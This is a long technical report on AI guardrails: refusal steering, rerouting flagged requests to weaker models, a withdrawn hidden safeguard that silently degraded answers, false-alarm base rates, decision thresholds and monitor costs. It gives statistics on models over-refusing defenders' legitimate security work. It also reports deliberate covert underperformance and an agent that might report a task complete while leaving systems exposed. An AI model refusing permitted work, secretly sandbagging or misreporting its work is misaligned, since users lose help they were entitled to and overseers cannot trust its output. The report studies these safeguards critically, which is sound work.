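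For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change how the request is written, through paraphrase, translation, punctuation or spelling mistakes. Five are harmless requests with the same structure, and five are harmless questions with the same alarming words. For a request to write a fake bank message that steals passwords, the second kind might be a request to write a bank's holiday notice, and the third might be the question "How common is phishing?"

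The researchers compared four ways of steering toward refusal. AST adds the refusal direction to every request. CAST adds the same direction at the same strength, but only when its condition holds. AlphaSteer computes a push that should vanish on harmless requests. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt, one that promotes refusal and one that counteracts it. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones that it did not refuse:

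| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 99 | 32 / 99 | 31 / 97 | 18 / 99 | 18 / 99 |
| AST | 96 / 67 | 90 / 63 | 88 / 48 | 87 / 28 | 63 / 95 |
| CAST | 83 / 82 | 68 / 91 | 82 / 71 | 59 / 77 | 45 / 95 |
| AdaSteer | 88 / 84 | 77 / 96 | 89 / 65 | 88 / 87 | 74 / 84 |
| AlphaSteer | 93 / 94 | 73 / 96 | 88 / 74 | 66 / 95 | 80 / 75 |

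On the four smaller models, unconditional steering (AST) caused by far the most refusals of harmless prompts, with Gemma refusing 72% of them. CAST reduced these refusals on all four models but also caught fewer harmful prompts. No method was best on every model. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen, while AdaSteer was clearly better on Gemma.

The pattern changed on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. AST did almost no collateral damage but missed more than a third of the harmful prompts, and CAST missed more than half. Since CAST uses AST's steering direction and strength, a strength too low for this model would limit both methods. AlphaSteer, which did little damage on three of the smaller models, did the most on this one.

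The changes in MMLU scores, in percentage points, tell a different story:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | −20.8 | −21.6 | −6.2 | −17.2 |
| CAST | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | −2.5 | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.9 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −10.2 |

An operator needs to test a guardrail on both MMLU and harmless prompts, because it can do well on one and badly on the other. CAST barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score, but the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral's score by only three points on the harmless prompts but by ten on MMLU.

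The kinds of harmless prompts affected also differ. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmless prompts that had the structure of a harmful one, and seldom those that only shared its vocabulary. With CAST, Gemma's losses came more from alarming words. Operators can use these patterns to choose which harmless examples to add when refitting the method.

Canesse and colleagues did not include a method of their own, which makes their comparison more neutral than most. On a second set of similar prompts written by GPT-4o, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, although CAST's average on harmless prompts fell from 80% to 74%. WildGuard, the classifier used to identify refusals, matched human reviewers' judgments on 93% of a sample.

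However, the scores depend only on whether the model refused, so a rambling or wrong answer to a harmless question counts as preserved behavior. Given how much AST lowered MMLU scores, models probably also gave worse answers to some of the harmless prompts they didn't refuse.

### Why measures of fluency disagree

Perplexity, the fluency measure in *GAPS*, is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

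where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token of a text. If every token gets a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16. Lower is better, but what the number means depends on the text. On Wikipedia sentences, a conditional method should rarely fire, so its perplexity mostly reflects false alarms. It says little about the answers in which the method does fire, and those are the ones that users see steered.

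Measuring perplexity on the steered answers themselves has the opposite flaw, because a model stuck repeating one phrase produces very predictable text and so scores very well.

Perplexity can improve while ability declines. Steering Gemma with DSAS and only the second GAPS test improved its perplexity on Wikipedia from 16.1 to 15.3, but lowered its average probability of the right answer on MMLU from 0.586 to 0.572.

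Task scores measure whether the answer is right, but not how the model writes. They also depend on the scoring method. If steering lowers the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.6, that option is still the most likely, so accuracy doesn't change. But the measure in *GAPS*, which averages these probabilities, falls by a third.

A human or language-model judge can notice repetition or an abandoned instruction, but the verdict depends on what the judge is asked. The claim about Turing and the turtles could be fluent. In another example, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen, in the role of a cyberbully, how to influence opinions about other people's looks. When steered toward the assistant persona, Qwen gave a fluent and harmless answer to a different question, explaining how to help people feel comfortable with their appearance.

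Automated judges may also fail on text that steering has badly damaged. O'Brien and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, with one feature steered at the highest setting, refused 88% of harmful requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones. But at that setting the model scored 1.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it had apparently stopped producing readable answers. At the next lower setting, the classifier counted 57% of the harmless requests as refused. The 0.1% may be a misprint, or the classifier may not have recognized the output as either a refusal or an answer; reading twenty of the steered answers would have shown which.

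## When should a flagged request go to another model?

Stopping, redacting and steering can leave a wrongly flagged user with less than a full answer. Rerouting sends the request to a second model that lacks the dangerous ability the detector guards against. A pharmacology student who asks how snake venom lowers blood pressure can still get a complete explanation, while someone designing a toxin gets only the help the second model can give.

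### How much a weaker model takes away

How much rerouting improves safety depends on how much weaker the second model is at the harmful task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives figures for several such tasks. The two are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is restricted to vetted partners. At launch, requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers normally went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

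With safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 9%. Suppose a classifier flags 100 requests, of which 90 are harmless and ten ask for exploits like these. If Mythos 5 answered them all, it would produce about nine exploits. Rerouting them all to Opus 4.8 would produce about one. Refusing them all would produce none, but it would also turn away the 90 harmless requests. In practice, rerouting should produce slightly fewer exploits than this estimate, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

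The gap in ability between the two models can also be small. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known software flaw from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded in 84% of tasks and Opus 4.8 in 78%, so rerouting those requests would reduce the capability available to the user only slightly. Rerouting would do even less about the fake bank message in the earlier example, because almost any model can write it. Rerouting a phishing request makes sense only if the second model is more likely to refuse it.

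Because the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already public. This standard is relative, so meeting it doesn't show that Opus 4.8's help is harmless.

The best model to receive a flagged request may depend on the request's subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while requests for offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also sends requests flagged by Opus 5's own cyber classifiers to Opus 4.8.

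### Handing over a conversation

The second model can't use the activations that the first computed. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Fallback credit*, the stored results of reading a conversation can be used only by the model that produced them, so the second model has to process the whole conversation again. If the classifier fires before the first model writes anything, the user just waits longer for the answer to begin.

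Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways the API can switch models partway through an answer. If the program receives text as the model writes it, the text already sent stays and the second model continues from there. The second model is given the first model's visible text but not its private reasoning. If the program waits for the complete answer, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts again from the beginning.

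Continuing avoids repetition but also lets the weaker model build on the stronger one's work. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned that into a working exploit. If the stronger model wrote the difficult step before the classifier fired, the weaker one might manage the rest. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the system blocked flagged requests, which suggests that the early turns produced little that would help an attacker. But those evaluations don't show what Opus 4.8 could do with the unfinished work.

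A safeguard can switch models partway through a long agent task even when the task has no harmful purpose. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. In Anthropic's test, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8 to the end. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If the switched trials account for the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable and Mythos, their average score fell by about 18 points (3.7/0.209), more than three times the 5.3-point gap between Mythos and Opus. The flagged tasks may be especially hard for Opus, or switching models mid-task may lower the score. Chance may also explain part of the gap.

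One flagged request can also affect later turns. In the API, if fallback is on, later turns go straight to the second model for about an hour. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the classifier again. The user may not have written that text, because the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads.

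### The Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers that triggered a visible switch to Opus 4.8. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Another safeguard, for work on frontier language models, at first operated without notice to the user.

The cybersecurity safeguard reads activations. A detector screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. For biology and distillation, Anthropic's announcements mention only "separate AI systems" or "smaller, automated AI systems", which could read activations, text or both. Its account of the frontier-development safeguard mentions classifiers but doesn't describe their inputs. The evidence from these three areas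 is therefore about rerouting and may not apply to activation-based detection.

In its launch post, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. The rate may also have varied widely between users, because Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A biologist might have had a fallback in nearly every session and a web designer in none. When Anthropic had another model try to get Fable to help with misuse, more than half of the conversations included a fallback.

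The apps switch models automatically, but the API returns a refusal unless developers turn on fallback. The refusal has a success status code (200), so a program that checks only for errors could pass an empty answer to its user. With fallback on, the response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other.

### The safeguard that users could not see

According to the system card's original announcement, reproduced on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), Fable would keep answering requests to help build frontier language models, but less effectively, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user". Examples of these requests included setting up the first stage of training, spreading training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

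Anthropic listed three methods as examples but did not say which ones Fable used. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector changes the activations, as in the methods described earlier, but here it would be used to make the answer less useful. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a system could apply only to flagged requests.

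Weakening a model in a controlled way seems to have been difficult. Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which it treated as apparent distress in the model. It reports that the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

The company said it added the safeguard because its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and because it worried about speeding up developers whose own safeguards might be weaker. It estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those shares can't be compared directly with the 5% figure, which is a share of sessions.

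Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academic researchers would not be able to test the model or use it for research in the public interest. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the user mkotlikov objected that Fable would secretly sabotage its own performance instead of refusing the request or passing it to a weaker model.

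Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, like those in the other areas. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and warned that users might see more false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions.

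### What secrecy costs

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to get around. An attacker who sees a block knows the prompt failed and can keep rewording it until a version gets through. A slightly worse answer gives no such signal. This may be why Anthropic expected more false alarms after the change, since a classifier that attackers can probe openly has to flag more borderline requests. Fortune's quotes from the spokesperson's apology don't include that explanation.

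But the same silence misleads people whose requests the classifier flags by mistake. An engineer with a legitimate project might spend days looking for an error in her code when the model had given her deliberately weaker advice. She can't report a false alarm she doesn't know about, so the operator loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier. Steering toward refusal is also hidden from the user, but she at least knows that the model declined.

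Outsiders would struggle to detect such an intervention. If 0.03% of traffic means 0.03% of requests, a tester who sends 10,000 typical requests will trigger it about three times and see three somewhat poor answers. Sending only requests about frontier development would help, but the tester also needs an unaltered version of the model for comparison, which in this case was Mythos 5, and most testers couldn't use it. People found out about the safeguard because Anthropic described it on page 13 of a document of more than 300 pages.

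*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, uses the episode to argue more broadly that hidden steering can override a model's published principles after training, without changing the principles or the model's original weights. For example, Anthropic's principles for Claude require it to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so. A company could apply hidden steering to one political party or even one person, and withdraw it quickly. Forethought proposes that AI companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and that they publish standards for the whole system instead of the model alone.

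Fable is evidence that a developer considered such steering practical enough to announce it for a widely available model. It isn't evidence that any company has secretly steered its models for political ends, and Forethought doesn't claim it is. The proposed promise would still be hard for outsiders to check, which Forethought acknowledges when it calls for third-party verification later.

### Which model did the testers test?

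A visible switch also causes trouble for independent evaluators, because a score for "Fable 5" may include answers from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects the rates that they met soon after launch:

| Test | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% | tasks, across ten tests, that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | exam questions that Fable declined |
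| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | long agent tasks that Fable declined, some of them midway |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% | questions that Fable declined |
| ProgramBench | 100% | tasks in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form |

Benchmarks contain far more advanced science and programming than ordinary use, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a typical user would see a fallback. ProgramBench involves analyzing a compiled program, which is also a common step in finding security flaws, though the benchmark doesn't test attacks. Anthropic reported no separate Fable score for ProgramBench because the company's cyber classifiers block the core task.

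The company Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with fallback answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores barely differed, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable declined them. The first score shows what a user with fallback gets, and the second shows what a program gets if its developer leaves fallback off, but neither measures the underlying model by itself.

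On Agents' Last Exam, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable worked on alone, 17.6% on tasks that involved Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These rates don't fit well with a fallback rate of 35%, which would give an overall rate of about 21%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of the tasks switched, so the evaluators may have calculated the rates over different sets of tasks.

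*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also states that flagged prompts never reached Fable. This can't be true of every case, since the cyber detector reads the model's activations and the API allows refusals partway through an answer. The article's own account of Agents' Last Exam includes switches midway through a task.

Evaluators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's evaluation software can now retry declined requests automatically and record which model produced each piece of text. But a score still describes the classifiers as they were on the day of the test, and Anthropic can retune them at any time.

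### The biology retuning

At launch, Anthropic deliberately used a very broad biology classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, so that it could release Fable for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise one. *Understanding AI* reported that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, but that the same question received a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

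On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version of the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to block and allow, and described harmless uses in more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now rarely trigger it. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it, and Anthropic advises against relying on Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

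Anthropic says the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products in its own testing. The figure counts all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones, and doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks are false alarms. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no rate of missed cases. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from better separating harmless requests from concerning ones and how much came from missing more of the concerning ones.

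The drop in false alarms seems to have been large enough to affect Anthropic's prices. By September, Anthropic was charging for biology requests that the classifier blocked before any output, citing a low rate of false positives in that category. It did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, which suggests that false alarms remained more common there.

### When an open refusal is better

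Anthropic calls an answer from Opus a "far better experience" than a refusal from Fable. The GPQA result supports this for self-contained questions, since many users with a harmless science question would otherwise have received no answer. A good second answer also makes each false alarm less harmful, so an operator can use a classifier that flags requests more readily. But the operator may then tolerate false alarms for longer than it should, because fewer users complain.

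Some users and developers would rather have a flagged request blocked than sent to another model. A user may be able to rephrase the question so that Fable will answer it, or may not want to pay for a weaker model's attempt. A developer who has tested an application with one model may not want a different model to answer customers. Anthropic lets app users turn off automatic switching, and developers can leave fallback off or name the models that may take over.

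mkotlikov, a critic of the silent safeguard, complained that Fable would neither refuse a request nor hand it to another model, the two honest options. Visibly switching models answers that complaint as well as refusing does, but it doesn't satisfy Willison, who objects to restricting this kind of work at all.

Rerouting an agent's task requires more caution than rerouting a chat. When a weaker model takes over a half-finished change to a company's database, it receives the text of the work so far but not the reasoning behind it, and its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. The system can pause so that a person can decide whether to continue with the second model or undo the change, but this delays the task. For a task left to run overnight, the operator could instead let the second model keep reading and planning but require approval before it changes anything.

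## How many ordinary requests are refused, and where should the threshold be set?

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The detector flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the flagged requests are harmful.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is low here because the base rate of harmful requests is only 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful, the same detector would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 495 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor estimate of precision in use.

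Catching the last five harmful requests would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would raise it to 66%.

Network security has the same problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains that a seemingly low false alarm rate can be a serious burden at the volume of real traffic, especially when a detector judges each packet of data separately instead of whole sessions. A guardrail that can fire on any token of an answer also makes very many decisions.

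### Requests, sessions and users

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰) of firing at least once in 100 harmless exchanges, if false alarms on different exchanges are independent. Over 1,000 exchanges, the chance is 39%. This matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps on one task, because a false alarm at step 80 can waste the work of the previous 79.

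The same detector can therefore have very different error rates, depending on what the operator counts:

| Unit | Assumed size | Share with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Request | – | 0.05% |
| Session | 20 requests | 1.0% |
| User, over a month | 30 sessions | 26% |

The rate of under 5% that Anthropic gave for Fable 5, for example, is per session. Reports of improvements can also mix units. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session for some users, which could include correct alarms. Anthropic also attributes part of the drop to a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. This lowers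 the number of blocked requests even if the detector is no more accurate.

False alarms across exchanges, like those across a bank of detectors, are seldom independent. Suppose the average rate is 0.05% per exchange, but all the false alarms fall in 1% of sessions. The rate in those sessions is then 5% per exchange, and 99% of them have at least one false alarm within 100 exchanges. Only about 1% of all sessions are affected, compared with 4.9% if false alarms were independent, but a small group of users can hardly work. An operator should check how false alarms are spread across users as well as how many there are.

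The measured refusal rate also depends on which conversations are tested. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three systems so that each refused 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The rate on public data was higher than the rate in actual use here, but it could easily be lower for a service with specialist users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier text classifiers had a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26% on those from the graduate-level GPQA. The team attributes these errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical content, because larger classifiers made fewer of them at the same level of protection.

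### When is an alarm worth acting on?

If 84% of alarms are false, it may seem wrong to refuse a request because of one. Whether it is depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the benefit of acting on a harmful request and C the cost of acting on a harmless one. On average, acting brings a benefit of pB and a cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

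which rearranges to

p > C/(C + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the same rule in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

If stopping a harmful request does 99 times as much good as a wrongful refusal does harm, then B = 99, C = 1 and the threshold is 1%. In the opening example, 16% of the flagged requests are harmful, which is well above that threshold. Refusing all 595 does 95 × 99 = 9,405 units of good and 500 units of harm. But if B is only 3, as it might be for mildly rude text, the threshold is 25% and the same refusals do more harm than good.

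These values are judgments. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that costs can be medical, monetary or psychosocial, and can include lost opportunities. For a guardrail, C should include the loss of the work the missing answer would have supported, which may be worth far more than the user's time.

The probability a detector reports must also be adjusted for how rare harmful requests are before it can be used as p in this rule. Engineers often train detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so a reported 50% means that the activations are equally typical of both groups. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a request scored at 50% has only a 0.01% chance of being harmful. For that chance to reach 1%, the activations must be about 101 times as typical of harmful requests as of harmless ones, so a system that refuses at 1% would need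 a detector threshold of about 99%.

The threshold may be too low even if 16% of all flagged requests are harmful, because requests that barely pass it are less likely to be harmful than the average flagged request. If fewer than 1% of these borderline requests are harmful, the operator should raise the threshold, even though flagging is worthwhile overall.

### Milder actions

A milder action does less harm to a wrongly flagged user. If C falls from 1 to 0.1 and B stays at 99, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But B also falls if the milder action prevents less harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in their formula by multiplying the harm at stake by the share of it that the treatment prevents.

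This share can vary widely. In Anthropic's tests, described earlier, switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 cut successful Firefox exploits by about 90%, but successful reproductions of known software flaws by only 7%. If we treat each drop as the share of harm prevented, the thresholds are:

| Action | C | Harm prevented | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 100% | 99 | 1% |
| Reroute a Firefox exploit request | 0.1 | 90% | 89 | 0.11% |
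| Reroute a request to reproduce a known flaw | 0.1 | 7% | 7 | 1.4% |

In the last row, rerouting is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, but it needs a higher threshold because it prevents so little harm.

An operator who can either refuse or reroute a request needs a second threshold to choose between them. For the Firefox requests, refusing prevents about 10.1 more units of harm than rerouting when the request is harmful, but is 0.9 units worse when it is harmless. Refusing is the better choice only when p, the probability that the request is harmful, exceeds 0.9/(0.9 + 10.1), or about 8%. The system should answer normally when p is below 0.11%, reroute between 0.11% and 8%, and refuse above 8%.

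In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the activation detector sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, but the system refuses only 0.05%, or about one request for every 110 escalated. The extra check has little effect on a harmless user, and it can prevent harm if the second classifier detects a harmful request.

Flagging a conversation for later review is milder still, but it can't stop the answer that triggered the flag. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding, without blocking anything. Its reported false positive rate is 1%, twenty times the 0.05% in the opening example. Users don't notice these false alarms, but people or software must sort through them. Flagging helps by preventing later misuse, so the B for blocking a weapon recipe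 doesn't apply.

### How Google chose a threshold

For the cyberattack detectors built for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. This seems to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common. If a share π of requests is harmful, the average cost per request is

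πB × (miss rate) + (1 − π)C × (false positive rate)

If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful (an illustrative figure, not Google's), B must be about 1,000 times C for the second multiplier to be ten times the first. The weights therefore imply that a miss is much worse than a single false alarm.

The team had originally given misses a weight of 1, which would make B about 200 times C, but changed it because the detectors missed too many attacks. These are the results for the same type of detector under both weightings:

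| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the weights also affect which of 100 trained copies of the detector the team selects.

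Under both weightings, the detector fires nearly ten times as often on harmless security questions as on ordinary prompts. The team considers occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable and gives them a weight of only 2. That weight didn't affect the threshold, because the data used to set the threshold contained no such questions. Classifiers that read text instead of activations can have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, flagged 14% of the same questions.

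### A concept can be present without misuse

Some false alarms occur even when the detector has correctly found the concept. A question about why a post counts as hate speech involves hate speech, and an analyst's question about what a piece of malware does involves malware. Understanding AI reported that Fable 5 switched models over the question "What is protein?", which is a biology question. Detectors that read activations may be particularly prone to these false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, though they give no figures.

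Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the problem among people defending computer systems. The researchers, from the company Scale AI, analyzed 2,390 single-turn exchanges from a competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, with large differences between tasks:

| Task | Refusal rate |
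|---|---|
| Making systems more secure (hardening) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Of the three 2024 models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The study didn't test activation detectors, so it is evidence about refusal in general.

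The reported refusal rates are also probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "could be used for", so a helpful answer with a warning could count as one. In a sample of 200 answers, this method classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35% as refusals. The sample can't be used to correct the 12.2% figure, because it evidently contained a much larger share of refusals than the full set.

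Alarming words explain only some of the refusals. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. These rates imply that only about 5% of prompts contained such a word, so nearly nine in ten refusals came from prompts without one. A classifier that used embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for one that used only the alarming words and claims of authorization. The models seem to have responded more to the subject than to individual words, and a detector trained to recognize a subject could also block ordinary requests about it.

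Refusals also clustered: of the ten prompts most similar to a refused one, 33% were also refused, compared with 12% for other prompts. A defender who spends an hour on one piece of malware asks many similar questions, so they are likely to get several refusals. A person can reword a question or do the work themselves, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might leave the system exposed while reporting that the task is complete.

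Models refused 21.8% of prompts that claimed the work was authorized and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claims from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers make them too. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) recommends that systems treat authorization as a separate signal, not just as text in a prompt. A verified security team should have a lower base rate of misuse and lose more from a refusal, and both are reasons to set a higher threshold for its account.

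Results for newer models suggest that refusing more harmless requests doesn't always add much protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38% of harmless biological sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 7%. The two models refused toxin sequences at similar rates, 83% and 76%. Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind.

Campbell and colleagues want safeguards to analyze intent better. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. The criteria are the request's contribution to an attack, its risk, its technical complexity, its usefulness for defense, and how often legitimate users make it. The first three help to estimate B, and the last two help to estimate C and the base rate. Technical content seems a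 firmer basis for a guardrail than stated purpose, because anyone can claim a good purpose and a detector can't check the claim.

### When the instruction is to avoid a topic

An instruction not to discuss something also puts the concept into the model's activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with 17 concepts, including weapons, fraud and white bears. For example, they might ask a model to describe an arctic environment and either add nothing, tell it to include a white bear, or tell it not to mention one. Linear detectors then scored the activations for the concept.

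In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score at layer 4 was 0.88 when the instruction prohibited the concept, 0.87 when it asked for the concept and 0.07 when the concept was absent. These scores come from the tokens associated with the concept, so the detectors could have recognized only its name. But the effect remained when the instruction described the concept without naming it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over layers and all tokens, Llama's scores were then 0.55 for the prohibited concept, 0.77 for the requested one and 0.14 for the absent one. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same order. Prohibited concepts usually scored lower than requested ones, but much higher than absent ones.

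The researchers excluded answers that named the prohibited concept, which left 375 of 408 in the main test of what the models wrote. The high scores are therefore not just due to models naming that concept.

If a bank tells its assistant never to write phishing messages, that instruction could raise the phishing detector's score in every conversation. The bank can check by running the same harmless conversations with and without the instruction. If the instruction raises the scores, the bank can retrain the detector with the instruction included in both the harmful and the harmless examples. Reading activations at a different token position or layer may also help. When Ramnauth and Scassellati read only the last token, the trace of a prohibited concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while the trace of a requested concept stayed strong.

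## What does the guardrail cost to run, and does stopping early save compute?

A guardrail changes a service's computing costs in three ways. Detection adds work to every request, the action may add work to flagged requests, and stopping an answer early saves the work of writing the rest. Measured against the cost of an ordinary answer, the average change per request is

D + f(A − S)

where D is the cost of detection, f is the share of requests that trigger the action, A is the cost of the action and S is the saving from tokens not generated. Because f is often well below 1%, D usually matters most.

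### The cost of reading activations

A linear detector does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a detector reading all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

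By the same method, running a guarded model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 billion operations per token. The text classifier would add about 15% to that, and the detector about 0.0007%.

Operation counts leave out the time it takes to move data. When Cunningham and colleagues were training detectors, moving saved activations out of the chip's fast memory took so long that recomputing them was faster. For a similar reason, a detector in use probably has to run on the same chips as the model.

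Rozenfeld and colleagues report that GAVEL adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model takes per token, or about 0.7%. Over a 600-token answer, that adds an eighth of a second to 19 seconds. GAVEL's detector is much larger than a linear one. Its first layer alone multiplies each of about 57,000 inputs by at least 256 weights, which takes nearly 80 times as many operations as the linear detector above.

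### Anthropic's two-stage system

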